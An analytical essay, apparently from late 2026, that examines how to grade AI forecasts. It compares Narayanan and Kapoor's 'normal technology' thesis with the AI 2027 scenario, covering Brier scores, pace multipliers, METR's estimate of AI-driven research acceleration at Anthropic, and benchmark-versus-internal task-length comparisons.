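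The 2035 entry is the most useful. If strong AGI arrives and comes into use by 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". In the original essay, they did not name a year by which any event would refute the thesis.

The 2029 entry does not distinguish the two camps, because both signed it. Before writing the statement, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had attended a two-day workshop that tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to everyone's surprise, failed. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, so all three thought it more likely than not that early 2029 would come without it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were certain of that, reaching early 2029 without it would be less than twice as probable on their view as on Kokotajlo's. Strong AGI by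 2029 would be much stronger evidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor gave it a 2% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 40%, its arrival would favor Kokotajlo's view by twenty to one.

Part of the 2029 entry may already have failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, cited an OpenAI model that had just disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and by December AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A defender could reply that mathematics is not quite science, or that people chose the problems. Still, few people reading the statement in November 2025 would have expected these results by the end of 2026. Both camps made this mistake, so it does not help a grader choose between them.

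Much of the rest of the statement is too cautious to grade, because no outcome would contradict it. The signatories think it "possible" that AI will match the best humans on all the usual benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be "that surprised" if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

### The case against probabilities

In their 2024 essay on existential risk, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argued that a democratic state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability alone is not a reason. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence.

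They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Human extinction by AI has no close precedents, and we can't learn from the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Another is to calculate from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but AI risk depends on politics and inventions that nobody can model.

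That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

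In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where a figure such as 10% a decade mostly reflects the unpredictability of events. In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander and his co-authors argue that estimates for nuclear war are not much firmer. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. These disagreements weaken the distinction, though a tenfold gap is smaller than the gap between low and high estimates of extinction from AI.

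The 2024 argument is persuasive about extinction, but it doesn't explain why Narayanan and Kapoor leave numbers off their own predictions. They object to the use of probabilities to justify public policy, and say in the same essay that they have nothing against forecasting as an academic exercise. Their own forecast also has the thing that extinction lacks, a set of similar past cases. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they name electricity, computing and the internet as general-purpose technologies that took decades to spread. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times out of n, the rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as

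(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Three out of three gives 4/5. That figure is very rough, but it shows how little three cases can prove, since they leave a one in five chance that AI will be the exception.

The figure also assumes that AI is comparable to electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer comparisons, and those took off within years. If Narayanan and Kapoor gave a probability, readers could see how much weight they put on each comparison. They have arguably already committed to a probability by calling their scenario the median outcome, but they haven't said what quantity it is the median of.

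### If no level of ability matters

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI could ever reach a level of ability that suddenly transforms the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, since the Manhattan Project had an obvious endpoint, a nuclear explosion, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They argue that AGI will have neither a clear endpoint nor immediate effects, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI will give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

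Some people define AGI by its effects. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a definition describes the world and not just a machine. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, and they won't. Others define AGI by how a system works inside, which is very hard to observe. Most definitions use test scores, but a system can do well on tests without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognize AGI only in retrospect, after it has spread.

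If no test result can count against the thesis, and nobody can identify AGI when it arrives, a grader needs to know what else could count against the thesis. The AI as Normal Technology essay suggests two answers.

Several years of GDP growth near 10%, starting before 2035, would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if AI did transform the world, a marked shift in how fast GDP grows would be a good sign of it. By their account, growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution, and the internet had little visible effect on GDP figures.

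The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the AI systems. But they say it might cause "some discontinuities in impact", and in a footnote to the guide they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

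Growth is a good test in hindsight, but it is slow for governments to use because it is the last effect to appear. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the growth figures will show it only after the transformation has begun. Alexander and his co-authors compare this to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and others trusted that things usually change slowly. The comparison is a little unfair, since the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is a way of preparing for surprises. But it shows why a thesis of this kind needs early indicators as well as late ones.

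Narayanan's slides already contain some early indicators. The results of uplift studies and surveys should change years before GDP does, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say now what results would worry them. They have made a start with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents. They plan to turn it into a warning system that shows when agents have become able to have transformative effects in a given field. They write in the guide that once agents reach that point, their own claims about non-technical barriers will come under much more strain. That is hard to reconcile with the subtitle of *AGI is not a milestone*, in which they say that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The two claims are consistent only if the subtitle rules out sudden impacts but allows gradual ones.

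### Does "normal" rule anything out?

Derek Thompson, a journalist who greatly admires the essay, lists things that have been normal for new technologies, including financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up, lost jobs, years of poor safety, and arms races between attack and defense. Almost anything that AI had done by 2026 could fit somewhere on that list. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, makes a related complaint. Its author had heard Narayanan describe a fairly near future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and wondered what would count as abnormal.

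"Decades" is just as hard to test. The AI Futures Project reports that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a probability of transformative AI by any date. Its writers had to guess from the essay's analogy between our position and that of people trying to foresee electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They took this to mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, but allowed that it might mean 25 or 200. A forecast that broad could not have failed by December 2026, only twenty months after the essay appeared. Thompson found in May that growth was average and American unemployment was under 5%. Those facts fit the thesis, but they also fit a version of *AI 2027* in which events happen a few years later.

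*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds a logical objection. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies, and therefore normal. But slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and a technology could spread slowly and still change human life more than anything before it. The paper rejects their thesis while accepting that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035.

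Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In the guide they call the core of the thesis "a very weak claim" that seems "almost tautological" to people who share their view of cause and effect. They explain that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology". They state the claim because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and they say that asking what 2035 or 2045 will look like makes sense only within that camp's worldview.

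That is a reasonable defense of the essay as a way of thinking, but if the thesis is nearly a tautology, it isn't supported when the next few years look ordinary. Only the riskier predictions attached to it can provide support, and those predictions need dates.

A grader should also score the economic and safety parts of the thesis separately. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments have different foundations. The economic argument is about slow adoption, while the argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its workflows. A disastrous AI-assisted cyberattack in 2027 would therefore damage the case for resilience but not the forecast of slow economic change. By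 their own account, then, one half of the thesis could fail without the other, although they say in the guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

Narayanan made the boldest prediction in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI was doing and some readers saw in it the start of an intelligence explosion. He replied that even if AI could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, there would be no "discontinuity". He expects that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that humans will remain the bottleneck because they will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize.

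He cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. By September, he wrote, many companies had more or less reached that level of automation, but they still needed engineers and were shipping software only moderately faster.

This prediction is risky, since most people in the AGI-race camp would expect something dramatic well before full automation. But the definition of "task" could make it hard to disprove. If a task is whatever people can specify, then whatever they still do is by definition not a task, and AI could do 100% of the tasks whether humans have half the work left or almost none. Employment and pay would be a better test. If AI did nearly all the coding and the number of software engineers fell by half within three years, Narayanan would have trouble calling that continuous. He does make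 an exception for "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. He thinks humans could lose control in that case, and he suggests regulating it.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They add in a parenthesis that they mean "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". This is one of the essay's riskier predictions, and it has attracted a public challenge with a date.

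The expected Brier score is the sum of two parts. One part, (p − q)², comes from the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q. Narayanan and Kapoor call the other part, q(1 − q), "irreducible error" because no forecaster can remove it. They think trained people have already brought the gap close to zero, so AI has almost nothing left to gain. If a candidate has an 80% chance of winning, for example, the irreducible error is 0.16. A team that forecasts 90% can expect a score of 0.17, so even a perfect AI could beat it by only 0.01 on average.

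It is unclear whether a lead of 0.01 is "meaningful". The AI would need about 170 questions like this one to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The team in the example might be as good as the AI at telling likely events from unlikely ones but overstate its confidence. A defender of the claim could then attribute the AI's entire lead to the team's poor calibration and dismiss it.

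Alexander and his co-authors agree that some forecasting error is irreducible, but see no reason why the best humans should already be at the limit. They suggest that a writer in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and a writer in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters. Teams with better tools have since passed both. Alexander and his co-authors concede that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose, because it may have less room for improvement than most fields.

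Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that they had never meant a fixed limit. Better polling reduces the error for everyone, and AI-assisted research on forecasting might too. They argued that forecasting is unlike chess, where a machine wins simply by calculating more. They added that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison.

That last point could make the claim impossible to refute. A human team that may consult the AI can copy its forecast, so the AI would never beat the team. The original wording mentions only "simple" tools, and a fair test should limit the team to those. Another test would be whether people who use the AI do better than the AI alone. In chess they did for some years, but according to the critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner became useless around 2013.

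The essay makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is even harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize an existing study because its subjects could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. An experiment with stakes high enough to satisfy them would be hard to run ethically.

Ren and Khoja (2025) made the challenge on forecasting in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* on 30 December 2025. They gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AIs would meaningfully outperform "most trained humans (working without AI assistance)" at geopolitical forecasting. They named no opponent, so this was a published probability, not a wager. The question would resolve yes if AI either beat unaided superforecasters or got a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

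These terms are much better than the original ones, but they describe a slightly different event. An AI could beat most trained individuals and still lose to a good team with a spreadsheet. Ren and Khoja could then say the event had happened, even though Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held. Ren and Khoja also say that the newsletter, under its old name AI Snake Oil, had predicted this would not happen "for at least a decade", but neither the Knight essay nor the guide contains that time limit.

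It is unclear whether AI had met the standard when the deadline passed. In May 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* counted the forecasting claim among predictions that were "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", without saying which. Ren and Khoja had not named a judge, a set of questions or a margin of victory, so people could dispute the answer even with good data. Their Brier score would be 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. Narayanan and Kapoor get no score either way because they gave neither a probability nor a date.

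In 1968 the international chess master David Levy made the same kind of prediction, but with a date, when he bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but would have lost if he had bet that no computer would ever beat him.

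## Can a forecast be graded before its deadline?

By 1975, seven years into David Levy's ten-year bet, no computer had beaten him at chess, so an observer could reasonably have trusted his judgment more than in 1968. How much more depends on when his opponents had expected to win. If they had expected a breakthrough in the final year, their failure to win by 1975 was very weak evidence against their forecast.

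### Twenty months without AGI

Suppose that in April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, would have given slightly less. The forecast covers 33 months, and 20 of them had passed by early December 2026. Assume that AGI, by the forecaster's definition, had not arrived by then.

To grade the forecast at that point, one has to know how the forecaster spread the 50% over the 33 months. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every month. The chance of getting through all 33 months without AGI is 0.5, so the chance of getting through the first 20 is

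0.5^(20/33) ≈ 0.66.

The forecast therefore implied about a 34% chance that AGI would arrive by early December 2026. A skeptic who gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027, spread over time in the same way, implied about 3%. AGI had not arrived by early December. The skeptic had given that outcome a 97% chance and the forecaster had given it 66%, so the evidence favors the skeptic by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should now put about 60% on the skeptic, a small shift after 20 months.

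Even at the deadline, non-arrival would favor the skeptic by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 against 0.5), while arrival would favor the forecaster by 10 to 1.

Other ways of spreading the probability make the interim evidence even weaker. If the forecaster put an equal share of the 50% in each month, the chance of arrival by December 2026 was 30%, and the ratio is 1.4 to 1. If all of the 50% fell in 2027, neither person expected arrival before then, and the evidence favors neither. *AI 2027* is closest to this last case, because its decisive events happen in 2027. Its co-author Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that progress this fast had about a one in five chance. A forecaster who gave 20% by the end of 2027, at a constant monthly risk, is behind the skeptic by only 1.1 to 1.

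Anyone who wants to learn more than this before 2028 has to look at the smaller events that were supposed to happen along the way.

### The pace multiplier

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Its method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether events are still roughly following it. If they are, the group estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

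The estimate in the last step is the pace multiplier. For a single measurement, the natural way to calculate it is

m = (months the scenario took to reach today's real value) / (months that have really passed).

If the world took ten months to reach the point that the scenario reached in five, m is 0.5. An event that the scenario places t months after its start should then happen after t/m months.

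The main result was that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The items behind the 65% figure differ greatly.

| Measurement | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2, on a straight line from 72% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.2 |
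| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | Between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | Near the level first assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. In the scenario, the best score rises 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The actual best score had risen 2.5 points by mid-2025. If scores rise in a straight line, that is about 0.2 times the scenario's pace (2.5/13).

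But the pace depends heavily on the starting point. In August 2025, a reader in the LessWrong discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%. From there, the predicted rise was 21 points and the actual rise was 10.5, a pace of 0.5. The grading date matters too. By the end of December, the best score had reached 81%, which was most of the predicted rise but four months late. Starting from 72% again, that is a pace of nearly 0.4.

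METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the longest ones a model completes with a given reliability. In the same LessWrong discussion, readers compared the newly released GPT-5 with a curve the AI Futures Project had published. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. One reader called this strong evidence against the model behind *AI 2027*.

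The curve turned out to contain an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that matched the scenario's speed. Progress was therefore either well behind schedule or roughly on schedule, depending on which baseline is used.

A grader judging the forecasters' record should use the curve they published, because readers relied on it and nobody else could have known what the correct one looked like. The corrected curve is better for guessing what will happen next, because a plotting mistake carries no information about AI. The project was right to report both numbers, although its summary describes time horizons as on pace.

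OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The project averaged the two into a single figure for the category, 80% of the scenario's speed. Neither measure moved at that speed, but the average is still a reasonable summary of commercial progress.

### How a corrected starting point lowered a grade

The lowest grade in the table, the 0.17 in the last row, is for the quantity that matters most to the scenario's plot. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, software research is 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI.

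The forecasters had to guess how large this speed-up already was in early 2025 when they wrote the scenario. METR later ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. The forecasters lowered their estimate. By late 2025, they thought the speed-up had grown to about the level they had originally assumed for early 2025.

The choice of starting point can change the grade. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the scenario had the speed-up growing from 1.15 to 1.40 over 2025, but it actually grew from 1.00 to 1.20. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.15, the speed-up rose by 0.05, against a predicted 0.25, which is 0.2 times the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.00, it rose by 0.20, which is 0.8 times the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland made this argument when a critic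 cited the 17% as a sign that the core of the forecast was failing. They said the line was about as steep as they had expected, but lower.

They had a point, and they had chosen the harsher grade themselves. But being lower also matters, because a line that starts lower reaches any given height later, and the scenario depends on reaching a height at which AI does most of the research. Kokotajlo also admitted that the forecasters were very unsure of the level because nobody had measured it directly, so the most important row in the table compared two of their own guesses.

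### Averaging the grades

The 65% comes from sorting the predictions into categories and then combining the categories. The result ranges from 58% to 66%, depending on how they are combined. Weighting all 15 predictions equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mostly from computing power, which was largely on schedule and accounts for seven of the 15 predictions, so counting every prediction equally gives it almost half the weight. The AI Futures Project preferred weighting by category because it was fairly confident about how much computing power companies would have, and much less sure what they would be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and the resulting grade was less flattering. But nobody had fixed the weights in April 2025, so a grader who wanted 84% could have defended that too.

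The choice matters because the multiplier determines the projected dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 0.65 of that pace, the transition would take place between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would end in July 2028 at 0.84 and at the very end of 2029 at 0.58. The project then moved its range back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

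All these dates are based on the assumption that events are following the scenario's course, only at a different speed. Some of the misses don't fit that assumption. The scenario had the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project thought the real lead was two months at most. A lead that short changes the nature of the competition rather than its speed, since no company could pause for three months without losing its place.

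A reader commenting on another assessment of the scenario objected more broadly that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one in which AI improves briskly until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. A good grade on the first is weak evidence for the second. People who see AI as a normal technology could accept nearly all of the scenario's claims about 2025, including those about revenue, and still expect 2028 to be unremarkable.

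### Other people's grades

Independent graders had started earlier. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2025, judged that the world was "roughly one month behind the scenario", since the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Someone discussing the scenario's progress pointed out that reaching a four-month target in five months is also a pace of 0.8. At that pace, the events of January 2027 would slip to June. Describing the same result as "one month behind" makes the delay sound fixed, but it would keep growing if progress stayed 20% slower than the scenario.

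The post also used "essentially" loosely, because the best SWE-bench score in December was still four points below the August target.

The most systematic effort from outside the project is a tracker of 53 predictions, run by a consultant in Hamburg. AI agents collect evidence every week, and the consultant approves each change of status. About a year after publication, the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

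The consultant summarized this as 27 of 53 predictions (51%) confirmed, ahead or on track. But 22 of the 53 had no real verdict yet, and of the 31 that did, 27 (87%) were doing well. Neither percentage can be compared with the project's 65% multiplier, because the tracker counts predictions and the multiplier measures speed. A prediction that comes true eight months late eventually counts as a full success in such a tracker, but it permanently lowers the measured pace.

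The tracker is also not fully independent, since it uses the project's own grading as one of its reference points. It found that predicted advances in raw ability were mostly running late, but some predicted security developments came early, a difference that an average would hide. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, which the scenario had placed in early 2027. The forecast could be graded a success because this happened, or a failure because it was a year off and came from a model that was supposed to be less capable.

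### From 65% to 90%

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) noted in April that progress had picked up that year, especially in coding. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August, it put the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

Part of the increase came from a change in which predictions the project graded. It had dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power, and had split the speed-up of AI research into two items, one for publicly available AI and one for what companies use internally. Dropping expired items makes sense for estimating the current speed, since a missed SWE-bench target from a year earlier is weak evidence of it. But it makes the new figure useless for judging the whole scenario, because grading only live predictions removes the worst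 misses once they expire.

The qualitative verdict was mixed. The project thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, about AI automating coding, was very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges its AI companies into one national effort, which had not happened.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later, a single report changed the verdict again. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

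METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The published evidence is mainly one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score's growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

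The interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its assumptions about how to analyze the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

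METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

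The main difficulty for a grader is that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. So outsiders can examine the index but not most of the evidence that METR found more convincing.

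The evidence they can examine is open to argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump, when the company introduced its large Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The unreleased models rule that out, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. But a jump and a lasting speed-up could have happened together. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and got a good fit when the line was 1.63 times as steep as before.

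Tadepalli (2026) questions the 80% in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. AI companies use computing power both to train models and to run experiments, and METR's confident statement covered only training. If Anthropic had greatly expanded its experiments, its research could have sped up without much help from AI. Tadepalli had largely endorsed the report in an earlier explainer, but changed position after more thought.

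### Five months ahead

On 10 November, five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that (0.72) to the original 1 gives about 1.7.

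METR's figure of 1.7 is ahead of the scenario's prediction of 1.9 for the end of 2026 because the scenario's figure is for software research alone, whereas METR's is for total progress, which also depends on how much computing power goes into training. If software and computing power normally contribute equally, making software progress 1.9 times as fast raises the total to only (1 + 1.9)/2, or 1.45 times its normal rate. A total of 1.7 would require software progress to be 2.4 times as fast.

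Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. New ideas also require experiments, so researchers' work has to speed up by much more than the software progress it produces. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers have to work about ten times faster to double total progress. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

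By November, 19 months had passed since the scenario's publication, so being five months ahead on this measure means a pace of about 1.25. In February, the closest equivalent measure had a pace of 0.17. AI had certainly become more useful to researchers in between, but much of the change came from replacing the forecasters' guess with an outside estimate. The grade moved so far in nine months that the February one was clearly unreliable, and the November one may be too.

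METR's range is wide enough to reverse the verdict. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra, then AI-driven acceleration is 1.24. Assuming equal contributions, both that figure and the 1.32 that comes from including other companies' models are behind the scenario. The "five months ahead" result comes from the central estimate, which METR described as highly uncertain.

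The announcement also reported a failure. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had published predictions from a mathematical model of AI progress. Even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. If METR is right, the model from August 2026 did badly even though it was much more careful than the same forecasters' scenario from April 2025, which did well.

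If a forecaster's model gave a result a very low probability, the measurement may be wrong rather than the model. Someone who really believed the 4% would put the odds against such an acceleration at 24 to 1. To conclude that it was more likely than not real, they would need evidence more than 24 times as probable if the acceleration was real as if it was not. METR's report, with its heavy redactions and its guess of 80%, is hardly that strong by itself. The forecasters must therefore have had little faith in their 4% or relied on other evidence as well. Both seem to be true. They listed possible reasons why their model had failed without settling on one, and they called METR's report the biggest of many influences.

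The forecasters still used the model as one of several methods. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI-driven acceleration had reached 1.7 in November, and took a new forecast from those. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. SAR is the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The model had given these simulated futures a very low probability, so their later course deserves some suspicion. The forecasters also relied on simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

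### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

On 21 November the technology writer Ramez Naam published an almost opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared the task lengths that forecasters use with data released by OpenAI and Google on how well their AI performs in their own employees' research.

For the same models at 80% reliability, task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The lengths in the original *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's AI was reliably finishing research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's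 was finishing tasks that take about 9.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Benchmark tasks must be ones that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which excludes most of the messy work researchers do each day.

The factor of 111 overstates the error in *AI 2027*, because the scenario's task lengths refer to METR-style coding tests. Dividing by 33 to adjust for this gives about 3.4, and the same division for Google gives 2.8, so the forecast was roughly three times too high. If task lengths double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, then task length was six or seven months behind the scenario in autumn 2026. AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it.

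The remaining factor of 33 to 41 is the difference between tests and real work. *AI 2027* gave no number for this difference, so it is not strictly a failed prediction. But *AI 2027* assumes that an AI that passes long tests can also do long jobs, and Naam's comparison is strong evidence against that. If the factor stayed constant, it would mean a delay of about 20 months at the same doubling time. Naam argues that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have under either the scenario or the METR trend. If so, the delay is growing too.

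An addendum to the essay considers three objections. One is that the index Naam uses to convert benchmark scores into task lengths may not be the best choice. Using a different index could change the factor of 33, but an error large enough to eliminate it would be surprising.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little Anthropic data because the company had published much less than OpenAI, and he calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's report irresponsible. The objection is hard to answer without that data. However, Anthropic would need a lead of around 20 months to explain a factor of 33, and in February the AI Futures Project had estimated the lead between the top American companies at two months or less.

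The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, or that make no sense without information the AI doesn't have. If more than a fifth of long requests are like that, no AI can reach 80% reliability on long requests. The measured task length would then stay short even as the AI improved, which is also what Naam observes.

Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right. A researcher can split a week's work into hundreds of ten-minute pieces, hand most of them to AI, and work much faster than before, even though the AI could not have done the whole week's work alone. But if people have to do the splitting and checking, research speeds up only until they become the bottleneck, much as Narayanan expects. For the scenario to happen, AI would have to take over the splitting and checking too.

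### What the camps would have needed to write down

The pace multiplier compares reality with only one story. To choose between two camps, a grader needs a probability from each for the same event, but only one camp gave a forecast for most of the events in this section. If Narayanan and Kapoor had given a 5% chance in April 2025 that AI would make AI research 1.7 times as fast by the end of 2026, METR's report would count heavily against them. They gave no such number, and they hold that faster research would not bring economic change much closer anyway. Tadepalli makes a similar argument about the forecast itself, saying that METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, while people who expect a slow transition mostly doubt the step from there to AI that is better than people at everything else.

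In February the AI Futures Project guessed that by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether an AI takeoff would begin in 2027. The evidence from November fits that guess better than it fits the headline claim of the project's update, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

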